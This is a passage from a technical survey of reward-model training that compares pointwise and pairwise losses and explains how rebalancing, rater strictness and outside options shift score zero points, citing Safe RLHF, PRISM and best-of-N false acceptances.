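A test of the levels used 100 responses that experts had picked as clearly good and 100 they had picked as clearly bad. The 32-billion-parameter OPRM trained without quality labels already scored most good responses above 5 and most bad ones below it. This may reflect what the underlying language model had learned about ratings before this training. Training with quality labels moved the good responses to between 7 and 9 and the bad ones to between 1 and 3. The test left out mediocre responses, where a threshold is most likely to fail.

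The labels also affected which response scored highest. On 500 role-playing questions with five to ten responses each, the top-scoring response was not bad 59.3% of the time with quality labels and 56.1% without, compared with 31.3% for a random choice. The role-play labels were detailed human annotations. For general data, the researchers used coarser labels from an AI model with light manual correction, and the results were mixed, which they suspect was due to label noise. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of verifiable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

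### Rebalancing moves the zero

Developers often balance their training data, because acceptable and unacceptable responses rarely come in equal numbers. This moves the zero of a score trained with cross-entropy. Suppose the developer keeps a share a of the acceptable examples and a share b of the unacceptable ones, picked at random. The odds that a remaining example is acceptable are a/b times what they were. The best score is the logarithm of the odds, so

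new score = old score + log(a / b).

If 20% of responses are acceptable, keeping all of them and a quarter of the others gives equal numbers. Every score then rises by log 4, or 1.39:

| True chance of being acceptable | Score without balancing | Score with balancing | Chance that the new score claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 0 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.77 | 94% |

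A system that answers whenever the score is above zero would now return responses with a one-in-five chance of being acceptable. Subtracting log(a/b) from every score corrects this. Weighting the two kinds of example differently in the loss causes the same shift and needs the same correction.

Balancing within each prompt is more harmful. Suppose a developer samples many solutions to each math problem and keeps one right and one wrong. If the policy is right with probability p on a problem, the shift for that problem is log((1 − p)/p), which is −2.2 for p = 0.9 and 2.9 for p = 0.05. A score of zero then means a 90% chance of being right on the first problem and a 5% chance on the second. The sampling has created a new prompt offset, even though the labels are absolute and the loss is pointwise. Subtracting the same number from every score can't remove this offset, but a developer who recorded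 p for each problem could restore the right proportions by weighting the examples.

The mix of good and bad responses can also change after training, for instance when the policy improves. The same formula gives the correction if only the proportions change, but no constant can correct the scores if the policy starts to make new kinds of mistakes.

### Labels that only record a winner

If labels only record which of two responses was better, training with a pointwise loss can't turn them into measures of absolute quality. In 2024, Sun and colleagues proposed training an ordinary classifier on preference data, labeling each chosen response 1 and each rejected response 0, and using the classifier's log-odds as the reward. This drops the paired structure that the Bradley–Terry model imposes, so developers can use any off-the-shelf classification method.

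Such a classifier learns how often a response wins. If a response that gives a dangerous dose and a good summary of a letter each win 75% of their comparisons, both score log 3, or about 1.10. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so half of the labels for any prompt are 1, even if every response to it is bad. This builds the same within-prompt balancing into the labels.

The classifier loss determines the constant C(x), which the pairwise loss does not. In the special case that Pukdee and colleagues analyze, the optimal score for a classifier trained on equal numbers of winners and losers is their log-ratio score with C(x) = 0.

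The win rate also depends on which answers a response is compared with. A passable answer would score 2.2 in a dataset where it beats a weak model's answers 90% of the time, and −1.4 in one where it beats a strong model's answers 20% of the time.

Comparing responses across different prompts would help somewhat, because the classifier would then learn how often a response beats one drawn from the whole dataset. A response with a dangerous dose should lose to most good summaries. Sun and colleagues also prove that, if scores within each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution such as a bell curve, annotators make fewer errors on these comparisons on average, because the gaps in quality are larger. But the zero point would still depend on the overall quality of the dataset.

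### Raters with different standards

Absolute labels depend on how strict each rater is, a problem that comparisons mostly avoid. Suppose two reviewers would both rate a response 6 out of 10, but one passes anything rated 5 or higher and the other requires at least 7. They would give the response opposite labels. If the developer assigns one of them at random, the response has a 50% chance of being labeled 1, and the score that minimizes the loss is zero. The score therefore estimates the log-odds that a randomly chosen reviewer from this team would accept the response, and hiring a stricter team would lower it.

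Reviewers often specialize, which makes the problem worse. If strict reviewers rate the medical answers and lenient ones rate the letters, the model learns to give medical answers lower scores. The developer may want a stricter standard for doses, but if the difference comes only from how reviewers were assigned, it adds another offset between prompts. An ordinal model can give each reviewer separate cut-points if the reviewers rate enough of the same responses to show who is strict, but the developer then has to decide whose cut-points to use.

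A shift in annotators' standards won't show up in accuracy on comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted 25% to 100% of their labels by one level to imitate annotators with miscalibrated standards. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, against 84.3% with the original labels, because the learned cut-points adjusted to the shift. If the labels were grades for single responses, the same mechanism would keep the responses in the same order but change what counts as "good".

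Careful instructions can reduce the disagreement. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 81,014 annotations of how native-like model responses sound in 47 language varieties, on a scale from 1 to 5. They wrote detailed grading criteria, screened the annotators with tests and trained one or two experts per language to give feedback. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged 0.84. However, the annotators rated each response while seeing two responses to the same prompt side by side, so the figure doesn't show how well people agree when they see a response alone.

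The same study measured how seeing two responses side by side affects language models used as judges. Each judge graded responses from 1 to 5, either one at a time or two together, without seeing the human grades. All eight judges did better when they graded two together. GPT-4.1's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the five grades, rose from 32.2% to 38.5%. The share of pairs for which its grades implied the right preference, including ties, rose from 41.7% to 59.2%. Showing the judges three graded examples helped less than showing them a second, ungraded response. Written criteria helped more when the judge saw one response at a time, adding 4.3 points of macro-F1 on average, compared with about 1 point for pairs.

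These gains come from changing how responses are judged, not the loss. The judge still gives each response its own grade, so a developer can train on those grades with a pointwise loss. But the human graders also saw responses side by side, so the gains may come partly from putting the judges in the same conditions. Side-by-side viewing could also make the grades partly relative, since a mediocre response may look better next to a terrible one. The earlier finding that people's ratings of single responses and of pairs often imply different orders suggests that this risk is real.

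### Ratings or differences between ratings

A developer who has ratings can also discard their absolute levels and fit only the differences between ratings for the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, call this value-difference regression and analyze when it leads to better choices between responses than value regression, which fits each rating with squared error.

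They assume that the true average reward has two parts:

r*(x, y) = f*(x, y) + b*(x).

The model can represent f*, but b* can be any function of the prompt. The paper calls b* a nuisance, and it has the same form as the prompt offset C(x). It could arise, for example, if a single, unusually strict reviewer rates all the responses to a prompt. Value regression tries to fit b* with a model that may be unable to represent it, which can distort the estimate of f*, the part that distinguishes responses. In value-difference regression, b* cancels.

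When the developer chooses from a finite set of candidate models, the guarantee for value regression contains an error term from b* that doesn't shrink with more data. The guarantee for value-difference regression has no such term. For linear models, whose score is a weighted sum of known features, neither method is always better. Taking differences removes the bias from b*, but the differences may carry less information than the values themselves.

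In one of their examples, a prompt has two kinds of response, with rewards θ and 2θ, where θ is the unknown number to learn. The second kind appears with a small probability p. Value regression can learn about θ from every rating. Value-difference regression learns only from pairs with one response of each kind, about 2% of pairs when p = 0.01, because two responses of the same kind have a true difference of zero. In simulations with 200 prompts and eight responses each, value regression did better when b* was zero. When informative pairs were rare, value-difference regression overtook it as b* grew.

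Lee and colleagues also trained linear scorers on a language model's internal representations of its own responses to 1,000 prompts from public datasets. They varied the number of rated responses per training prompt from 2 to 512. With 64 or more, value-difference regression had significantly lower regret, meaning that the response it scored highest fell short of the best available one by less. With 512, regret was 9.7%, 13.0% or 24.0% lower, depending on which of three reward models supplied the ratings. A reward model's scores can contain arbitrary prompt offsets, which this method removes, so its advantage might be smaller with human ratings.

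None of this tests absolute level. Lee and colleagues subtract each prompt's average from both the predicted and the true rewards before measuring the error, so a model that scores every response to a prompt 10 points too high has zero measured error. Regret also depends only on choices among responses to the same prompt. These measures are right for best-of-N, where b* is a nuisance term. But for a system that must decide whether to answer, b* may contain the information it needs, such as whether every answer to the question is poor. Value-difference regression can't learn b*, however many ratings it gets.

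### Fewer false positives from comparisons

Pointwise training seems to do badly at the threshold for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open process reward model, accepted 69.3% of the incorrect steps in PRMBench, a test of step-by-step reasoning.

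They attribute such errors partly to cross-entropy training on unbalanced labels. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of full solutions are. A solution with one mistake still contains many correct steps. If a model can't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones, cross-entropy trains it to give each step a 73% probability of being correct, which is a score of about 1.0. This probability matches the training data, but a 50% threshold then accepts every doubtful step.

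PRISM uses the pairwise loss to train on pairs of a correct and an incorrect next step after the same partial solution. It adds difficult negatives by presenting a later step from the same solution too early, and it moves from easy pairs to hard ones during training.

| Training | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 examples | 61.1% | 7.1% |
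| Pointwise loss, 132,000 examples with added negatives | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Full PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The added negatives helped little with the pointwise loss, so the pairwise loss and the ordering of the pairs seem to matter. But each drop in false positives comes with a rise in false negatives, and lowering every score or raising the threshold would have the same effects. The pairwise loss doesn't determine where the scores fall relative to a fixed threshold, so part of the improvement in the table could come from a lucky shift in the scores.

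Agrawal and colleagues address this by varying the threshold, and find that PRISM has a better trade-off between the two errors than the original model. The full method therefore separates correct from incorrect steps better, though the comparison doesn't show how much the pairwise loss contributes. At the threshold in the table, PRISM still accepts nearly half of the incorrect steps. A developer who wants a different balance of errors needs labeled steps to choose another threshold.

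## Combining pairwise and pointwise losses

Comparisons separate similar responses well but leave the level of the scores open. Labels on single responses fix the level but carry less information about small differences in quality. A developer who has both kinds of data can train one model on both. For a pair of responses with labels z⁺ and z⁻, the joint objective is

L = L_pair + αL_point = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + α[ℓ(r(x, y⁺), z⁺) + ℓ(r(x, y⁻), z⁻)],

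where ℓ is the binary cross-entropy for one response and the positive number α sets the weight of the labels.

Raising both scores by the same amount changes only the pointwise term, so the labels alone determine the level. This can be made exact. The pairwise loss pushes the two scores in opposite directions with equal strength, so its slopes add up to zero. If the scores can vary freely, the slopes of the pointwise loss must then also add up to zero at the minimum, which gives

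σ(r₁) + σ(r₂) = q₁ + q₂,

where q₁ and q₂ are the chances that a reviewer accepts each response. The two predicted probabilities have the right average for any positive α. The pairwise term can only make one higher and the other lower.

Sometimes the same scores minimize both losses. In the earlier example, reviewers accepted one response 90% of the time and another 60%, so the best pointwise scores were 2.20 and 0.41. That gap corresponds to an 86% preference for the first response. If annotators prefer it 86% of the time, these scores also minimize the pairwise loss, so they are optimal for any α.

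But people often prefer a response for reasons that don't affect whether it is acceptable. Suppose reviewers accept each of two responses 90% of the time, and 75% of annotators prefer the first for its style. Training on the acceptance labels alone would give both a score of 2.20. With α = 1, the best scores are 2.73 and 1.83, so the model predicts acceptance rates of 94% and 86%. With α = 0.1, the best scores are 2.85 and 1.77. In both cases the scores still have the right sign, but the predicted acceptance rates are wrong.

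### Safe RLHF's cost model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used a joint loss of this kind to measure harm. It trained one model on comparisons of helpfulness and another, the cost model c(x, y), on judgments of harm. A higher cost means a more harmful response. Annotators first marked each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked the responses to each prompt by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness. Both responses in a pair could be safe, or both unsafe.

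Write y_w for the more harmful response in a pair and y_l for the other, and let s be +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The loss is

−log σ(c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_w · c(x, y_w)) − log σ(s_l · c(x, y_l)).

The first term is the usual pairwise loss. The other two are binary cross-entropy terms in compact form, which push the cost of an unsafe response above zero and the cost of a safe one below it. Since these two terms have no coefficient, this is the joint objective with α = 1.

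For the two answers that recommend twice and ten times the safe dose for a child, a centering penalty would give costs such as −0.5 and 0.5, and the label terms would add up to 1.45. Costs of 1 and 2 have the same gap, and therefore the same pairwise loss, but the label terms add up to only 0.44. The cost model can therefore learn both that the two answers are harmful and which is worse.

Dai and colleagues justify the label terms by imagining a response y₀ on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of exactly zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that y is more harmful than y₀ is

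σ(c(x, y) − c(x, y₀)) = σ(c(x, y)).

An "unsafe" label then counts as a comparison in which y was more harmful than y₀, and a "safe" label as one in which y was less harmful. Nobody has to write y₀, because the loss uses only its cost. The argument assumes that annotators' safety labels follow the same logistic curve as their comparisons. If annotators are much more consistent in their labels than in their comparisons, no single set of costs fits both.

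The cost model's zero point matters when the model is used to train a policy. Dai and colleagues maximized average helpfulness while requiring the average cost, plus an adjustable margin, to stay at or below zero. A multiplier on the cost increases while the policy violates this limit and decreases once it complies. Adding 2 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged but could make a compliant policy violate the limit.

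The results suggest that the zero was in about the right place, at least on average. The costs of responses from Alpaca-7B, the starting model, were split almost evenly around zero, and human annotators marked 53% of its responses harmful. Across three rounds of training, the sign of the cost matched the safety label for 96%, 85% and 86% of test responses. The cost models ranked 74% to 76% of pairs correctly.

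In an ablation, the researchers replaced the cost with the output of a plain safety classifier, and harmlessness improved much less, though they show this only in a plot. Without the cost model's ability to classify, they could no longer adjust the multiplier to the level of harm, and the method became a fixed weighting of helpfulness against cost. Both kinds of supervision therefore seem to have contributed.

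σ(c) can be an unrealistic probability even when c has the correct sign. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) uses the same cost loss and reports an average cost of −11.64 for Beaver-v1, the policy from the first round of Safe RLHF. If costs were log-odds, a response with this cost would have about a 1 in 110,000 chance of being harmful. After two more rounds of training, people still judged 2.45% of responses harmful, although on different prompts.

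An average cost below zero does not mean that most responses are safe. The policy that Liu and colleagues consider best has an average cost of −0.58, with a spread of ±16.70. If the costs roughly follow a bell curve, close to half of its responses have costs above zero, on the unsafe side.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) dropped Safe RLHF's label terms and trained their cost model on comparisons alone. They described the label terms as artificially inflating and deflating costs. Their method returns a policy only if a statistical upper bound on its average cost is at most zero. The zero in this test is arbitrary unless something else anchors the costs. The bound accounts for the error from testing a limited number of responses, but it doesn't establish that a cost of zero corresponds to an acceptable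 level of harm.

### Pairs of right and wrong answers

The two losses never pull against each other if every pair contains one good response and one bad one. Yuan and colleagues relied on this in 2024 for Eurus-RM, a reward model for reasoning tasks, which they describe in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*. For pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, their loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) − log σ(r(x, y⁺)) − log σ(−r(x, y⁻)).

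This again has the form of the joint objective with α = 1. The preferred answer is always labeled 1 and the rejected one 0, so fitting the labels also widens the gap between the two answers' scores.

The formula requires no separate labels, but "chosen" means "good" only because of how the researchers built the pairs, as with the math pairs of Di and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues used only the pairwise loss for their general preference data, where a chosen response may be bad or a rejected one good.

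Even when answers are labeled correct or incorrect, a score of zero need not mean a 50% chance of being right. A dataset with one right and one wrong answer per problem is balanced within each prompt, as described earlier, so the score doesn't reflect how often the policy solves each problem.

### When both responses are good

Suppose that both responses in a pair are acceptable and annotators always prefer the same one. The pairwise term pushes the worse response down, while its label pushes it up. If the better response stays at a score of 2, the worse one settles where the two slopes are equal:

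σ(r − 2) = α σ(−r).

With α = 1, the solution is r = 1. With α = 0.1, it is about −0.65, so an acceptable response gets a negative score only because annotators compared it with a better one.

| α | Score of the worse response | Predicted chance that it is acceptable | Predicted chance that it loses to the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.65 | 34% | 93% |
| 0.24 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
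| 4.2 | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 10 | 2.65 | 93% | 34% |

A large α causes the opposite error. When α exceeds about 4.2, the label pushes the worse response's score above the better one's.

This example depends on holding the better response's score at 2. If both scores could rise freely, every term in the loss could become small. Scores of 10 and 5, for instance, make each term smaller than 0.01. The terms therefore conflict only when something limits the scores. In practice, something usually does, such as short training, a penalty on large weights, or features that good responses share with bad ones.

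Noisy labels also limit the scores, but they make a wrong sign less likely here. If reviewers accept each response 90% of the time, the two predicted probabilities must average 90% when the loss is at its minimum, so the lower one can't fall below 80%, however small α is. This guarantee again assumes that the model can adjust both scores freely.

### The criticism in Certifiable Safe RLHF

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that Safe RLHF's cost model errs when it compares two harmless responses. It must give one of them the higher cost, and they claim that with enough comparisons this cost ends up above zero.

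Pandit and colleagues illustrate the claim with a very safe response fixed at a cost of −0.9 and a slightly less safe one that loses every comparison with it. Both are labeled "safe". If the loss contains about twice as many comparison terms as label terms, it is lowest when the less safe response has a cost of 0.1, which counts as unsafe. Five responses produce ten pairs and five labels, so they conclude that five responses are enough to cause this error.

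This count doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both responses' labels in every pair. With five responses, each one appears in four pairs, so it has four comparison terms and four label terms. The ratio is one to one for any number of responses. With that ratio, the same calculation gives the less safe response a cost of −0.45, which is on the safe side. The example also leaves out comparisons with unsafe responses, which would lower the less safe response's cost further, and it fixes the cost of the very safe response, which could also fall in training.

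The objection does apply if a developer counts each label once but each comparison separately, or chooses a small α. This is a weighting problem that a joint loss can avoid.

Pandit and colleagues also give examples of safe responses to which Safe RLHF's cost model assigned positive costs. In one, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response, which advises calling a locksmith or waiting, has a cost of 0.80. In another, the user wants to get sensitive information out of government databases. The response refuses, calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical", and has a cost of 0.70. The researchers plausibly attribute these costs to keywords, but the examples don't support the argument about pairs because they don't compare either response with a safer one.

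Their replacement is trained only on labels. They fine-tuned the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat with binary cross-entropy on 2,500 labeled prompts with responses, including ordinary responses, safe responses with sensitive terms, and harmful responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The output ranges from 0 to 1. A response counts as unsafe if it contains information that could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's intent.

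They then generated responses to 1,000 prompts with each method's policy and had both cost models judge them. Human experts checked the responses that a cost model had marked safe.

| Policy | Cost model | Marked safe | Confirmed safe by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 (91%) |
| Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 786 | 714 (91%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 (94%) |
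| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 898 | 842 (94%) |

The two cost models are right about equally often when they mark a response safe, but Safe RLHF's model rejects far more responses. At least 714 of its own policy's responses were safe, and it accepted only 86 of them, or at most 12%. Its costs could be uniformly too high, in which case a higher threshold would recover many of the safe responses. The model could also be ranking safe and unsafe responses poorly, and results at a single threshold don't distinguish the two explanations.

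The new cost model also did much better on XSTest, an external set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. On the Safe RLHF policy's responses, it scored 0.91, close to the human score of 0.89, while Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.07.

Such low figures are hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured on their own data, though the prompts and the definition of "unsafe" differ. Pandit and colleagues were also testing a rival against their own method, mostly on prompts they had collected and with a standard they had set. The two cost models differ in training data and base model as well as loss, so the comparison can't show that removing the pairwise term caused the improvement.

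The policy results have the same limitation. Human judges compared responses to 1,172 prompts and favored the new method over Safe RLHF 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half a win. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, the new policy gave 106 safe responses and the Safe RLHF policy gave 22, but the new method's own cost model classified the responses.

The new method also changes how it penalizes the policy for harm, applying a fixed penalty with weight λ only when the average cost exceeds the limit. When Pandit and colleagues varied λ in an ablation, all the responses at λ = 30 fell within the safe region according to their cost model, but many became less helpful. This ablation does not measure the effect of α, and they leave separating the effects of the cost model and the penalty to future work.

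In Dai and colleagues' ablation, by contrast, a plain classifier did worse than the joint loss. This ablation is closer to a controlled test because it changed only the cost signal, though they too were testing their own method. A clean comparison would train the same network on the same responses with and without the pairwise term and measure errors at several thresholds.

### Separate heads for preferences and ratings

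A developer can also keep the two scores separate. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network with two output layers, called heads. The preference head gives a single score and learns from comparisons with the pairwise loss. The rating head predicts ratings for several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, and learns with squared error. The total loss is the sum of the two losses, and the datasets need not share any prompts or responses.

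The model no longer has to use one score for both ratings and preferences, so it can give two good responses high ratings while their preference scores are far apart. The two tasks interact only through the network's shared features.

Zhang and colleagues tested the heads on RewardBench, where guessing gives about 50%. These are the average scores with Gemma-2B as the base model:

| Training data | Preference head, trained alone | Preference head, joint | Rating head, trained alone | Rating head, joint |
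|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 comparisons and the UltraFeedback ratings | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |

With the larger base model Mistral-7B, joint training raised the rating head's score from 76.3 to 80.7 with the larger datasets and from 66.0 to 79.9 with the smaller ones. After the researchers added a small network that weights the attributes, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0, compared with 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings.

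Each joint model learned from both datasets and each baseline from only one, so some of the gain may come from more data. Joint training is still useful for developers with few ratings, since comparisons are easier to collect. But RewardBench only tests whether the better response scores higher, not whether a predicted rating of 4 matches a human rating of 4.

The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the average predicted rating is at least c times the preference score minus a constant ε. This may be a very loose constraint on the absolute level of the preference score. The theorem assumes bounded features, so both scores are bounded too, and a large enough ε makes the inequality true for any two heads.

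The preference head's zero point therefore remains arbitrary. This affects one of the three scoring methods that Zhang and colleagues propose, which averages the outputs of both heads, because half of any prompt-specific offset in the preference score carries over into the average. A developer who needs a threshold should apply it to the rating head and use the preference head only to choose among the responses that pass.

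### A judge with a consistency penalty

A judge that writes its verdict in words can give pointwise scores and a pairwise ranking together. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe such a judge for Indian languages and English in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, a report by Gnani.AI. It reads two responses, reasons about them, and then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks one above the other, with no ties allowed.

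The researchers trained it with GRPO, using these rewards:

- 4 points for ranking the right response higher
- a deduction that grows with the error in the ranking's strength and in each helpfulness score
- a deduction of 0.5 if the scores and the ranking disagree
- −8 if the program can't read the verdict

The consistency penalty ties the order of the scores to the ranking but doesn't affect their level. Scores of 5 and 4 agree with a ranking just as well as scores of 2 and 1. The deduction for errors in the helpfulness scores sets the level. It is 0.6 times the sum of the two responses' Huber losses, each of which is half the squared error for errors up to 1 and grows linearly after that. If both scores are two points too high, the deduction is 0.6 × (1.5 + 1.5) = 1.8, more than three times the penalty for inconsistency.

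The deductions also provide a training signal when the ranking reward doesn't. In 78% of groups, all of the judge's sampled verdicts picked the same side, so the 4-point reward didn't distinguish between them, but the deductions still favored the more accurate scores.

The judge has 26 billion parameters and scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a benchmark of comparisons, while a judge with 235 billion parameters scored 87.3. On the hard part, where style and substance favor different responses, the smaller judge scored 86.4 and the larger one 77.4. These scores again measure only how well the judges order responses. Raj and colleagues used a language model to label the preferences in their Indian-language data and haven't checked the judge against human preferences in those languages. They report no run without the consistency penalty, so its effect is unknown.

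They then used the judge to train a policy, and valued the forced ranking because it guarantees that the rewards within a group differ. But when every response in a group is bad, one of them still gets the highest reward. Preventing this would require adding a minimum helpfulness score.

### Choosing α

There is little direct evidence on how to choose α. Safe RLHF, Eurus-RM and the two-headed model add their losses without a coefficient, and their main experiments don't compare weights. Dai and colleagues' ablation tests only the extremes of no labels and labels alone.

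Leaving out the coefficient is also a choice of weight, and its effect depends on whether the losses are averaged or summed and, with squared error, on the rating scale. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and 5,000 labels and adds the average loss on the comparisons to the average loss on the labels. Each label then counts 20 times as much as each comparison. If the developer sums the individual losses instead, they count equally. With squared error, multiplying all the ratings by 10 makes the squared errors 100 times as large. A value of α from one project may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

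The example with two good responses gives a rough lower limit. Suppose that the better response stays at a score R. At r = 0, the comparison pushes the worse response down with a slope of σ(−R), and its label pushes it up with a slope of α/2. The worse response therefore stays above zero only if

α > 2σ(−R).

The limit is 0.54 for R = 1, 0.24 for R = 2 and 0.09 for R = 3. If an acceptable response loses to four better ones that each score 2, and its label appears only once in the loss, the limit rises to 0.95. If its label appears in each of the four pairs, as in Safe RLHF, the limit stays at 0.24. Repeating the labels therefore protects the sign of the score, and α doesn't have to be retuned for each number of responses.

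A developer can train with several values of α, the weight on the pointwise loss, and measure both accuracy on held-out comparisons and the pointwise loss on held-out labels. For best-of-N, only accuracy on comparisons matters, and α could be zero. A system that decides whether to answer needs a low pointwise loss, so somewhat lower accuracy on pairs of good responses may be worth accepting. The held-out labels should cover the kinds of prompt that the system will receive, because comparisons can't correct the level of the scores on prompts that the labels miss.

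## Letting annotators reject every candidate

A joint loss needs acceptability labels as well as comparisons. A developer can collect some of both with a single question by adding an outside option, so that the annotator either picks the best response to a prompt or answers "none of these". Rho and Lee (2025) train a reward model on such choices in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*. They take their formula from economics, where the outside option is often to buy nothing.

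### The choice and its formula

Suppose an annotator sees J responses. Each response has some value to the annotator, and so does rejecting them all. The annotator perceives each of these values with some random noise and picks the option that looks best. Let R be the value of a response minus the value of rejecting everything, so that "none" has a score of zero. If the noise is independent across options and follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the probabilities are

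P(yᵢ) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(Rⱼ)) and P(none) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(Rⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the J responses. The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), the term for "none". Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm gives

Rᵢ = log(P(yᵢ) / P(none)).

The score is therefore the log-odds of choosing the response over rejecting everything. At zero the two are equally likely, and above zero the annotator is more likely to choose the response.

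For example, suppose two responses score 1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are 2.72 and 0.61, and the denominator is 4.33. The annotator picks the first response with probability 63%, the second with 14%, and "none" with 23%. Adding 2 to both scores leaves the odds between the responses at 4.5 to 1, but lowers the chance of "none" to 4%. If the annotator then answers "none", the loss, again the negative log-probability of the actual choice, is 3.24 instead of 1.46. A prompt offset no longer cancels, because it changes the responses' scores while the score for "none" stays at zero.

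In training, each "none" answer lowers the scores of all the responses in the set. When an annotator picks a response, its score rises by more than the other scores fall combined. If the scores can vary freely, these effects balance when the predicted share of "none" answers equals the actual share, so the actual share determines the overall level of the scores.

The formula contains both losses from the previous section. With a single response, P(y) = σ(R), and training uses the ordinary binary cross-entropy. With two responses,

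P(y₁) = σ(R₁ − R₂) × (1 − P(none)),

so the loss is the pairwise loss plus a term for whether the annotator accepted anything. The developer has no α to choose, but the acceptability label now applies to the whole set. When an annotator picks one response, the label doesn't show whether the other was acceptable too.

### What the zero assumes

The formula implies that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are shown. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Rho and Lee consider it a tolerable approximation for responses to one prompt, but note that similar responses would need a more complex noise model.

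A policy often gives nearly the same answer to a prompt several times. Suppose annotators accept a certain answer 73% of the time when they see it alone, which corresponds to a score of 1. If they see four near-copies of it, they should still reject the set about 27% of the time. The formula predicts only 8%, because it counts each copy as a separate chance of acceptance. To fit the 27% rate, training has to lower each score by log 4, to −0.39, so a response that most annotators accept would have a negative score. The shift is larger on prompts where the policy repeats itself more, so it acts as a new prompt offset. Showing some responses both alone and in sets would reveal this shift.

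The value of rejecting everything, which sets the standard a response must meet, can also differ between prompts. Rho and Lee expect annotators to demand more of a factual answer than of creative writing. They don't estimate this standard separately, since the score already measures each response against it. A poem and a chemistry answer that both score 1 have the same odds of beating "none", but the chemistry answer may have met a much higher standard. These scores suit a system that decides whether to answer, but are less suitable for a developer who wants training examples of equal quality.

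Annotators may also choose "none" for reasons other than poor quality. *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020) studies models in which people decline to choose because the choice is difficult, but always accept an option offered alone. An annotator who can't decide between two good answers might therefore click "none", and Rho and Lee's formula would lower both scores. A separate button for ties should reduce the problem.

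### Why more candidates can bring more false acceptances

A false acceptance occurs when a system returns an unacceptable response that the reward model scored above zero. Rho and Lee argue that on hard prompts, where the policy rarely gives an acceptable response, increasing N in best-of-N sampling makes false acceptances more likely.

The cause is a selection effect. Suppose every response to a prompt has a true score of −1, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. A single response then scores above zero 2.3% of the time, compared with 17% for the highest-scoring of eight responses and 52% for the highest-scoring of 32. The reward model is equally accurate in each case, but best-of-N picks the response whose error raises its score the most. With 32 candidates, the winner's score averages about 0.03, more than a point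 above its true score.

To extend this to prompts with some acceptable responses, Rho and Lee consider sets with a fixed number k of acceptable responses. Every additional response is then a bad one, which can only increase the chance that a bad response wins with a positive score. But drawing more samples also tends to increase k, and this always works against their claim, because replacing a bad candidate with a good one can't make a false acceptance more likely. Rho and Lee treat this effect as negligible or even favorable to their claim when acceptable responses are rare. It hardly matters while N is small, because few sets then contain a good response, but it can dominate when N is large.

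A simple case shows both phases. Let p be the chance that a response is acceptable and f the chance that an unacceptable one scores above zero. If acceptable responses always outscore unacceptable ones, a false acceptance requires that all N responses are bad and at least one has a positive score:

P(false acceptance) = (1 − p)^N × [1 − (1 − f)^N].

With f = 10%, this gives:

| N | p = 0 | p = 2% | p = 20% |
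|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 8 | 57% | 48% | 10% |
| 16 | 81% | 59% | 2% |
| 32 | 97% | 51% | 0.1% |
| 128 | 100% | 8% | 0% |

For p = 2%, the risk peaks at about 17 samples and then falls as the system starts to find good responses. It keeps rising only on prompts that the policy can never answer acceptably. Rho and Lee limit their claim to cases where N is not large enough, but their derivation doesn't show how large N must be before the risk starts to fall.

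The fall depends on good responses outscoring bad ones. If the reward model gives its highest scores to some unacceptable responses, increasing N will eventually turn those up, and false acceptances may never disappear. This resembles the ceiling Iyengar found for imperfect verifiers.

### A threshold that rises with N

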